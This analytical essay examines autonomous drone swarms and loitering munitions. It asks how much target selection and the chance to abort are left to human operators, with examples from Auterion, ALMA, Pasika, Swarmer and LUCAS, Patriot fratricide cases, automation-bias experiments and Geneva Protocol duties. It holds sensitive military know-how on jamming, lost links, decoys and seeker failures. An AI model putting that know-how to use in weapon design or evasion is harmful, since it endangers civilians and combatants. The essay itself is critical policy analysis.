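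The method also depends on what the lead drone's camera shows. Five points on one tank fit into one picture, but with 24 vehicles strung out along a road, the operator would have to move the camera and mark them in turn. At ten seconds each, the first mark would be almost four minutes old by the time he made the last. The software would have to either keep following every marked vehicle or find it again, and finding it again is a recognition task that the farm demonstration avoided. Manson reports that Auterion has controlled two swarms of 11 drones each, but the number alone is little evidence of how the operator chose the targets.

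### What the commanders in Swarm Forge approve

The Florida test was a preview of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous drone swarms. The Pentagon picked 27 participants, including Auterion, and tests their drones in rounds called Crucibles. A defence official told Manson that people in these rounds are "on the loop". The drones may find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice.

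If the drones need that confirmation, the commander is in the loop, whatever the official called it. Anyone comparing such systems should ask what the drones do if the commander isn't paying attention.

In the June round, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the area of operations, and the commanders rejected the proposals. The official suspected that the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

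It is more surprising that the pickups were outside the area than that they were misidentified. Telling two kinds of pickup apart is hard, but a drone that has its own position and the boundary can reject an object outside the area without recognising it. Engineers could put that check in separate software, as they could with a closed list of targets.

The June round is the best public evidence that requiring a person's approval can stop a wrong attack in such a system. That evidence comes from an anonymous official, and the Pentagon has not published how many targets the drones proposed, how long the commanders had to review each one, or whether they approved any wrong targets. The number of targets and the time for review matter because a commander who examines three proposals in a minute may catch an error that he would miss if he had to examine thirty.

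The same official said the Pentagon had not yet found a company that could do everything it needed, so it was counting on a "team of teams". Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir were to take part in the third round, planned for September, which was to include launching several drones from one launcher.

Meier says that, for now, a human commander always checks a target that AI has found and chosen before letting the drone strike. Manson writes that the technology can already run the whole process without a human, and Meier says that whether to use it that way is a political decision. The commander's approval therefore depends on how the customer uses the software, and an army could drop that step without buying a different drone.

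### Ukrainian drones that wait for a target

Pasika is a system from Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv. As The Straits Times describes it, the drones find their own way to an area people have defined in advance and circle there, communicating by radio. The operator identifies targets and tells the drones to strike them.

This arrangement automates the journey and leaves finding, identification, assignment and approval to a person. It also lets the operator decide late, when a drone is already near the target and less can change before it hits. Drones can also circle while they wait for the operator. If five arrive together and each assignment takes ten seconds, the last one circles for 40 seconds before the operator gets to it, by which time a missile would have hit something. The wait uses some battery, but the drone can still strike if the target is still there.

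An operator with the call sign Samosud, in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, says Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown individually. His account carries some weight because he uses the system and did not make it, but he is one person and gives no figures. The Straits Times does not specify how many drones one operator usually has in the air.

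Swarmer, another Ukrainian supplier, gives the drones slightly more autonomy. In its first reported combat success, in September 2025, one operator found a target with a scout drone, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. The Wall Street Journal reports that small groups of drones running Swarmer's software decide among themselves which attacks first and when, and that one Ukrainian unit has used the software more than 100 times.

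Swarmer says it has also tested groups of up to 25 drones. With two bombers and one target, the operator has one target to judge. With 25 drones, he would still have one if they all attacked the same depot, but 25 if each attacked a separate target. Letting the drones agree on their order would not help him judge any of those 25. Swarmer's figure does not show which kind of attack the company tested.

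### A drone that ranks its own targets

According to the accounts, a person picked or confirmed the target in all these attacks. In January 2026, a single drone in Sweden picked the target itself, with no other drones to coordinate with. The weapon, called ALMA, comes from BAE Systems Bofors, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software.

After someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched the area, found possible targets and ranked them. It flew to the top-ranked target, an armoured engineering vehicle, and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. A pilot was standing by and could have taken over.

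People had shaped the drone's choice of target before take-off. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a map a human had drawn. RBC-Ukraine reports that it ranked the vehicles by priorities people had set, and Tom's Hardware adds that people had also set the parameters for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle. When the drone ranked that vehicle first, it was following an instruction more than judging the battle.

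Formally, people delegated little more to ALMA than the Tornado crews had delegated to Brimstone near Sebha, but ALMA leaves more time for a person to decide. During the 200-second search, someone with a picture from the drone could have examined 20 objects for ten seconds each. The next two minutes were enough to check the chosen object several times. There was therefore time for a person to choose the target. Scaleout gives jamming as the reason for leaving the choice to the drone, since a drone that needs no communications can finish its mission when they are jammed.

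A drone that ranks targets also needs a limit on what it may attack, because if it finds no armoured vehicle, a lorry or a tractor may rank first. People can set that limit by listing the permitted target types and having the drone do nothing if it finds none of them. The accounts of the Swedish test do not cover that case, because the armoured vehicle was present. Tom's Hardware reports no combat use of ALMA and no purchase order for it yet.

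### After the last button press

Most accounts of these systems explain how the operator starts the attack but not whether he can stop it. "None described" in the table means that the sources mention no way to stop the attack, though one may exist.

| System | Weapons | Who picks the targets | Ways to stop after the order | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemyx, Florida | 3 | Operator | None described | Auterion, The Straits Times |
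| Auterion drones, Maryland | 5 | Operator, by marking a tank on a screen | None described | InternetUA |
| Pasika | Not published | Operator | Drones circle until he assigns a target; none described after that | The Straits Times |
| Swarmer, first reported success | 2, plus a scout | Operator, using the scout | None described | The Straits Times |
| ALMA | 1 | Drone, by priorities that people set | Pilot can take over | Tom's Hardware |

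The operator can use any such option only while he has a link. Chip.pl reports that under Nemyx, each drone continues its task even if it loses all contact with the operator. This makes military sense, because an enemy could otherwise stop every attack with a jammer. But it also means that a jammer can keep the operator from stopping the drones. If a bus drives up to the target after the link has failed, the commander can't call off the strike, even if he can still see the bus.

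A drone that loses its link after the operator has picked a tank for it carries out the operator's decision. If it loses the link earlier, it could fly home, circle until its battery runs low, or choose a target itself. Only the last of these would take the choice of target away from the operator. Chip.pl does not distinguish between losing the link before and after the operator picks a target. It also does not report that anyone cut the link during the Florida test, so the test is no evidence of how the drones behave without one.

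ALMA has two safeguards: the drone can complete its mission without communications, and a pilot can take over when there are communications. Scaleout designed it for conditions without communications, in which the pilot could not take over.

According to Chip.pl, Meier said the customer trusted the system enough to put live warheads on swarms that the operator did not directly control, a level of trust he called historic. He is right about the trust, but a customer can trust a system too early.

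### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would change how an operator gives orders. The software is meant to turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the competition to build it opened on the day of the Florida test, with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, runs the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

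Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led DAWG, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why.

If a commander says, "Attack the tanks on the north road before noon, and keep away from the school," the software has to work out which road he means, how many metres "away" is, and whether an armoured recovery vehicle counts as a tank. Each answer changes what the drones may hit. A menu would be slower, but it would make him enter the distance himself. With a spoken order, the software chooses the distance, and he won't know what it is before he approves the attack unless it appears on his screen and he reads it.

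Keeping the language software out of targeting is harder than it sounds. A program that translates "tanks" into a list that includes recovery vehicles has helped select targets, even if another program flies the drones. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control the drones, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. OpenAI, which takes part in the Pentagon competition through a partner company, limits its contribution to functions such as voice control and excludes target selection. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project.

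The Decoder describes a six-month competition in five phases, with the later ones covering target acquisition and eventually engagement. The competition was still running ten months after its launch, and on 19 November the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme. In the announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser of the department's unmanned systems office says the work will cut operators' workload and expand commanders' options. The announcement does not give the number of vehicles per operator or an error rate.

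ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced workload and could connect different vehicles. The department plans to publish results when the competition ends. Workload alone would be a poor measure because it also falls when an operator stops checking. Evaluators could test Donovan's requirement by pausing an exercise and asking the operator what each group of drones was about to attack.

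In August, NODA AI (2026) announced a separate $100 million contract for software of the same general kind. The sum equals the competition's maximum, but the company did not link the contract to the competition. It says that missions continue to follow the commander's intent as communications degrade. The software can then act only on the intent the commander expressed earlier, without confirmation that he still wants the attack.

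### Software for a drone that has already gone to war

LUCAS is an American one-way attack drone that is modelled on the Iranian Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000. American forces first used it in combat in the opening salvoes of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and fired it in large numbers, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine obtient la capacité* (2026).

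On 19 May, more than eleven weeks after the war began, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Pentagon had selected its program Hivemind to let groups of LUCAS drones coordinate. The drones in the opening salvoes therefore flew without Hivemind, and 45eNord.ca describes nothing else that would have made them a swarm.

Shield AI planned an autumn demonstration in which one operator would command a swarm by controlling a lead drone that the others would follow, according to HuffPost Greece. It is unclear whether the demonstration has taken place. A Pentagon official was more cautious than the company, telling Defense Daily only that the department had taken "the initial step to integrate and assess Hivemind" (*Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*).

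The company says both that humans "remain in control of strike decisions" and that Hivemind lets machines "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". These statements are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the first describes how the armed forces will use LUCAS and the second describes what the software can do, much as with Meier's drones.

A test in Oklahoma suggests another way to reconcile them. In June RBC-Ukraine relayed Shield AI's account of a flight in which its Hivemind software coordinated two very different types of drone. The software started with a general mission plan, received new information in flight, and redistributed targets among the drones without human intervention. If people had approved every target on the list, they could still claim to control the strike decisions, as MBDA claims they do with Orchestrike. The report does not specify whether the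 software could add targets to the list.

In Oklahoma, one drone flew high and relayed signals between the ground station and the other drones, so that orders could get through when jamming blocked the direct path. This is a more promising answer to jamming than letting the drones carry on alone, because the operator can still intervene. However, it also makes the relay drone an obvious target.

Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, says the company has shipped hundreds of AI pilots to Ukraine for one-way attack drones, and that ten out of ten drones now hit their targets there, up from one in ten. The 45eNord.ca report of his claim gives no sample size or independent check. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only whether drones reach their targets, not whether someone chose the right ones.

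The Pentagon sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. The Pentagon also plans to have a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

### Has a swarm fought yet?

Small swarms have probably been used in attacks. Even two of Swarmer's bombers count as a swarm if they determine between themselves which attacks first. The evidence comes from the company and from soldiers who use its software, and nobody outside those groups seems to have examined what the drones exchanged during an attack.

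Reports about Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx, changed over the year. In January, according to Chip.pl, the company expected a Nemyx swarm to be used in combat for the first time within months, in Ukraine. In March, The Straits Times wrote that Ukrainians might already be using it. In April, an Auterion representative told Janes that thousands of planned drones would be able to run Nemyx. But Manson reported in August that drones with Auterion's technology in Ukraine still operated individually. Meier counts 6,000 autonomous strikes there, hundreds of them with software that helped identify the target, and by Manson's account individual drones carried out these strikes. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told her that he could not comment.

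Claims about larger swarms rest mostly on the number of drones involved. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian attacks on 13 March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. But a large attack doesn't require a swarm, since Operation Spiderweb had already used 117 drones with a pilot for each. The Straits Times also credits Israel with the first combat swarm, which tracked down Hamas rocket crews in Gaza in 2021, but says it is unclear how the drones communicated.

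There seems to be no public confirmation that either side in the war with Iran used a swarm in this sense. Iran launched thousands of drones and the United States fired LUCAS drones in large numbers, but an observer on the ground cannot tell from the number of explosions whether the drones shared data. Confirmation would require something like flight records in which one drone changes its target after another fails.

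Some Ukrainian analysts thought in March that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale. A participant in Swarm Forge also told Manson that the radio links were difficult to get right. Until those networks improve, operators in combat will mostly direct groups small enough that one person could look at every target if he took the time.

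## Wrong targets and the chance to stop an attack

An operator who looks at every target can still approve the wrong one, and an accurate weapon will then hit it. Software that picks targets can make the same mistake. Whether the mistake leads to a strike depends on what the weapon's seeker can recognise and whether a person notices the error in time to stop the weapon.

### What a seeker can recognise

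A seeker measures only a few physical properties of an object, and each kind of measurement leaves room for confusion.

| Measurement | What it suggests | What could look much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Outline in a camera image | A tank | An inflatable tank, or one outside a museum |
| Radar echo | A pickup truck full of fighters | A school bus |
| Heat | A vehicle whose engine has been running | The same vehicle after its crew has given up |
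| A marked patch of pixels | The object the operator marked | The same object with a family now sitting behind it |

Surrender is hard to recognise from sensor data. A good camera might detect a white cloth on a turret, and engineers could train software to respond to it, but a radar seeker would get almost the same echo with or without the cloth. It is no easier to tell whether a tank is still in military use, since one that a farmer is towing away for scrap has the same shape. Software that searches for tanks may not detect the people beside them unless someone designed it to.

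Cambridge researcher Taniel Yusef pointed out to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that a person's status as a lawful target can change instantly (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, evidence transcript, 2023). A soldier who has just thrown down his rifle looks much the same from above as he did a second earlier.

Another witness, the software engineer Laura Nolan, retold a story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about two navy pilots on a training exercise. One of them tried to fire a dummy missile. The aircraft's software detected that something was blocking the tube and selected another tube, which held a live missile. The software worked as its designers intended, but none of its measurements indicated that this was an exercise.

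### Rain, clutter and decoys

Fog hides outlines, heavy rain weakens radar echoes, and a day of strong sun can make a rock as warm as an engine. Roofs, wrecks and fences add other shapes and echoes.

Recognition software typically gives each object a score and accepts those above a threshold. Suppose a tank scores 80 in clear weather and 60 in heavy rain, while a bus scores 55 in both. With a threshold of 70, the weapon ignores the bus but misses the tank in the rain. With a threshold of 50, it finds the tank in both conditions but also attacks the bus. A threshold of 58 would separate them, but the engineers could know that only if they had tested the software on such a bus in heavy rain.

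Yusef warned the committee that an arbitrary change in such a boundary can put a protected object in the target group or leave out an important target. People set the boundary and label the pictures from which the software learns, so human error enters the system long before launch. She added that two systems with a claimed accuracy of 80 per cent may not be equally good if different people labelled their pictures.

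A good decoy gets a high score because it resembles a real tank. The drones in Auterion's Florida test hit inflatable tanks, as intended. In war, hitting a decoy would be a failure, and it could kill people if the enemy had set up the decoy beside an inhabited house.

Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher who studies human-machine teams, recommended to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that software alert the operator when it is uncertain or when a situation is unlike its training. Such alerts would help with the tank in the rain, but less with a decoy or with the white pickups that drones proposed attacking in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials in June 2026. An object that closely resembles a training example is unlikely to trigger an alert. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow told the same hearing that sensors can fail or "downright lie", and that it is hard to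 tell a rare event from an error.

### Two per cent, twenty-four times

Suppose that each of 24 weapons has a 2 per cent chance of choosing a wrong object. This figure does not describe any real weapon. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 24 weapons choose correctly is 0.98^24, or about 62 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 38 per cent. The average number of errors is 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 per salvo.

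Errors are independent when they come from chance differences between the weapons, for example when one seeker views a lorry from an odd angle. But the weapons in a salvo usually run the same software, with the same examples and threshold, so they share any flaw in it. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that the conditions on the day trigger such a flaw and cause all 24 weapons to choose the wrong target.

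| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per salvo | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chance of at least one error | 38% | 2% |
| Chance of two or more errors | 8% | 2% |
| Chance that all 24 err | Practically zero | 2% |

The average number of wrong strikes is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how the danger differs. If errors are independent, a commander should expect a wrong strike in more than a third of his salvos, nearly always one or two at a time. A shared flaw leaves nearly all his salvos faultless, but in a few of them wrong strikes kill many people.

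The shared flaw is also harder to find in tests. If an army tests 20 salvos, independent errors will almost certainly appear in at least one, but there is a two-in-three chance that the shared flaw will appear in none. The army would need to test about 150 salvos for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. Even that many tests would miss it if they all took place in a dry desert and the flaw appeared only in snow.

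When the same error affects many targets, a person who checks each one has more chances to notice it. If he spots each wrong target only half the time and his mistakes are independent, the chance that he misses all 24 is about 1 in 17 million. But if every picture is blurred in the same way, or his instructors have taught him to trust the software, he may well miss all 24.

So far the 2 per cent error rate has applied to each weapon. If it applies instead to each object that the software examines, the share of wrong targets depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. In a target area with 24 tanks and 600 civilian vehicles, software that mislabels 2 per cent of both kinds would correctly identify 23 or 24 of the tanks but also mistake 12 civilian vehicles for tanks, so about a third of its targets would be wrong. In an area without civilian vehicles, the same software could not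 make that mistake.

### Ten seconds or an hour

The law of war can oblige an attacker to cancel a strike, but he can only do so while the weapon is still flying and able to turn away. The time he has to spare is

time left = flight time − (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit)

The 200-metre dash in the Maryland demonstration lasts 10 seconds at the assumed speed of 20 metres a second. If a car pulls up beside the tank as the dash begins, the operator needs 3 seconds to notice it, 4 to decide and 1 to send the command, provided he has a link. The command then arrives with 2 seconds to spare, when the drone is 40 metres from the tank. If the car pulls up more than 2 seconds into the dash, he is too late. With a link delay of 3 seconds, like that of some drones in Operation Spiderweb, he would have no time to spare even if the car was there when the dash began.

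By the same calculation, a munition that circles for an hour (3,600 seconds) gives him 3,592 seconds to spare. In both cases he cannot prevent harm from anything that happens in the last 8 seconds, but those seconds are 80 per cent of the 10-second dash and only 0.2 per cent of the hour.

But the munition spends most of that hour searching and waiting. Once it dives at a target, the operator has only the length of the dive to stop it, which may be no longer than the drones' dash. He may also need more than 3 seconds to notice a change after watching an uneventful picture for 59 minutes. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, told the Lords committee that drone pilots get tired, leave low-risk decisions to the machine and are unprepared when a high-risk situation suddenly arises.

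An operator in the loop must approve an attack before it happens, while one on the loop can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a U.S. Army study of air defence, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels. But if the operator is too slow to notice a car, he loses only a chance to attack when he is in the loop, whereas the car's passengers are attacked when he is on it.

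### One minute at a Patriot battery

A crew with a minute to decide can still fire at the wrong target. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the crew of an American Patriot battery, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an object that seemed to be coming straight at them. The system's computer had classified the object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The crew fired, and their missile killed both airmen on board.

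The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors found by the British board of inquiry. One was that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them.

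The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying the aircraft, so it gave the crew no independent reason to believe the classification. Other units might have provided better evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

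The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting was risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept approaching.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules of engagement, in what they perceived as self-defence. This is consistent with the British board's view that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

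In a second incident during the invasion, the Patriot system misidentified a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot. In a Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database, Thomas Ricks reported that a military investigation traced the incident to operators at two Patriot batteries, among others. A second battery adds little safety if it runs the same software and its crew has had the same training.

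### A known flaw

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a failure rate of 18 per cent. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, puts coalition flights at about 41,000, so the batteries shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. Some 60 Patriot units were watching, and they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could occur, as with the 600 civilian vehicles.

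Patriot's errors also came from a shared flaw. A series of operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but according to Hawley, designers did not fully correct this and the crews' training never covered it. Crews practised fixed drills, and inexperienced people often held key posts. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who directed the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had taught them.

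The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the crews engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles and none of them did damage. The board recommended more human oversight and control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. An army can't always know in advance whether it will face such an attack, and a crew that has learned to trust the system for one will also tend to trust it on a quiet night with friendly aircraft overhead.

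### Giving way to a random robot

The Patriot crews had learned to trust one system. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also defer to a machine they have just started using. In their first experiment, 135 participants played a drone-strike simulation. They saw eight pictures in a row for 0.65 seconds each, with each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried.

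After each answer, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had told participants that it could be wrong and stressed that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. If they had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent, so they kept correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

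Holbrook and colleagues wanted to convey grave stakes, not to model how armed forces identify targets. An operator who can look again at a live picture is better placed to identify a target than someone trying to remember a mark they saw briefly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave participants more information. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had a reference guide and 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

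In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate the risk from any one piece of bad advice. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

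Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove that it does. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, but the difference remained after adjustment for practice scores. The surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished theirs.

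Both groups "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to change. If so, the figure is very weak evidence that people distrust good advice far more than they follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

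The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly, but together they suggest that operators resist bad advice better when they have something to check it against. Even the cadets' result may overstate how well operators would resist bad advice from weapons that propose targets, because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An operator who sees the software's proposal first never forms that separate opinion. The cadets also never had to notice a danger that the software had failed to flag, which is the main task of an operator on the loop.

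### Longer acquaintance and planted mistakes

A machine's advice can still sway people after they have worked with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then asked them how they would weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers, and the share was about 48 per cent with either kind of adviser. Of those 30, 28 changed their answers again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians.

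The cadets were making a moral judgement, not approving a target, and some might have changed their minds even without advice, since no group answered a second time without it. Still, the result suggests that a human second opinion is not automatically safer than a machine's, because a colleague who confidently calls a bus a tank may be as persuasive as software that makes the same mistake.

Nolan told the Lords committee that eliminating automation bias was "probably a pipe dream". The week before, she had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting bad advice from ChatGPT. An army could at least measure the problem in its own crews. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in what operators believe to be a machine's output and recording who reports them. In its hypothetical military example, operators who miss obvious errors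 are considered possibly over-reliant, and if many make the same kind of mistake, commanders might require a checklist. The drills would be most useful if the planted errors resembled the software's real ones. For that, someone would have to pass on the software's test results, which nobody effectively did for the Patriot crews.

### Would machines harm fewer bystanders?

Human crews also shoot at the wrong targets. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed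 training and failed equipment. Requiring a human decision did not prevent either mistake. Still, single cases cannot settle whether it is safer to trust the machine, since the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs and the Patriot crews to doubt theirs.

Speed is one clear advantage machines have over human operators. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after the launch and asks whether it would not be better if the weapon could break off the attack by itself. In the 200-metre dash, the operator needs 8 seconds to stop the drone. Software that took half a second could give the command to stop as late as 10 metres from the tank, although the drone might not be able to turn in that distance.

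Such software would have the same trouble recognising children as any other, but a false alarm would usually mean only a missed target. An army could therefore let software call off an attack long before it trusted the same software to start one. The army would have to accept that an enemy could exploit this by making military targets look civilian.

People also sometimes spare those they may lawfully kill. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served as an American soldier in Afghanistan. A girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. A machine might have correctly classified her as a lawful target, but the soldiers did not shoot. Comparing soldiers and machines only by how often they misidentify targets would leave out this kind of restraint.

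A fair test would present the same scenes to crews working alone, crews with software that suggests targets, and the software alone. The scenes would include buses, decoys, bad weather, soldiers surrendering and civilians who arrive after approval. The organisers would count the military targets missed as well as the bystanders hit, because a weapon that never fired would hit no bystanders. They would also have to consider how often commanders would attack. If a weapon halves the harm from each strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, the total harm rises by half.

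Neither Holbrook and colleagues nor Kahn and colleagues made this comparison, because both studied people receiving advice and neither let the software decide alone. The Patriot inquiries examined real deaths, but no second force was defending the same airspace without automation. Devitt argues about what machines might do but does not measure it. To distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent by the usual statistical standards, each group in the test would also have to judge about 2,300 targets. That is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible with live missiles, and the test would need many different scenes to expose a shared flaw.

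## Whether decisions made before launch are enough

Software could not take over soldiers' legal duties even if it made fewer mistakes than they do. The law of war imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines", as the United Nations' expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) wrote in its December 2025 draft. A crew that fires 24 missiles and cannot call them back can meet its duties only before launch.

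Most of those duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States accepts many of the same rules as customary law without being a party. The drafters had bombs and shells in mind and did not settle how many targets one decision may cover.

### Four duties and 24 vehicles

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that his targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. He can do this once for a whole group if the same evidence covers every member of it. For example, weeks of surveillance may show that only the army uses a fenced tank park. But on a public road, he learns little about the last vehicle in a column from a good look at the first. If he is 99 per cent sure that each of 24 vehicles is military, and the evidence for each is independent, he can be only 79 per cent sure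 that all of them are (0.99^24).

Article 51 of the protocol also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one. The rule was a response to area bombing. A salvo that hits four tanks in four streets arguably respects it, since nobody aims a missile at the houses in between. But if the crew draws the target area around the whole village, the seekers search among the houses too, and the reason for the rule applies.

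The attacker must also refrain from an attack if he can expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose 23 tanks stand in open desert and one stands beside a house with ten people inside. The attacker could weigh ten possible deaths against destroying all 24 tanks, or against destroying only the one beside the house. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it measures the advantage of an attack as a whole, which permits the first calculation. But Article 57 separately requires the attacker to minimise harm to civilians, so he should leave out the tank by the house if he can do so without undermining the strike. He can therefore make one assessment for targets with similar surroundings, but must assess the exceptions separately.

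An attacker can largely meet the duty to take precautions once, before launch, by choosing the weapon, the hour, the direction of approach and the target area. Weapons that divide targets among themselves complicate this, because Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the objective that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. If an attacker has 24 missiles for 30 similar tanks, the six tanks left over should be the ones nearest to houses. Ranking targets by vehicle type cannot produce that result unless someone adds the danger to civilians to the ranking.

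An attacker cannot fulfil the duty to cancel an attack by deciding for a whole group of munitions before launch. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and this information usually concerns one vehicle. If a crew with a link to its missiles sees a bus pull in among the tanks, it should stop the missile heading for the bus. If the missiles follow a shared rule, the crew may not know which missile that is and may have to abort them all.

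Article 57 does not forbid weapons that nobody can recall after launch, such as artillery shells. Taken alone, the duty to cancel an attack would even favour a crew that sees nothing after launch, because the duty applies only when a reason to cancel becomes apparent. The duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm closes part of this gap. Under that duty, a commander who has two suitable missiles and thinks a bus may well enter the target area should fire the one he can stop after launch.

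### What the parties mean by control

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote one of the more detailed definitions of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for the British campaign group Article 36. They want the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. They also want the user to have accurate information about the weapon, the intended result and the context, and to be able to judge and act in time. Timely intervention must be possible, and someone must be accountable.

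Lawyers now expect a commander to apply the law to each attack at the tactical level, such as a strike on one compound. Roff and Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "attack" to cover larger areas and longer periods, until a person approved a whole operation with a single legal judgement that hardly applied to any event within it.

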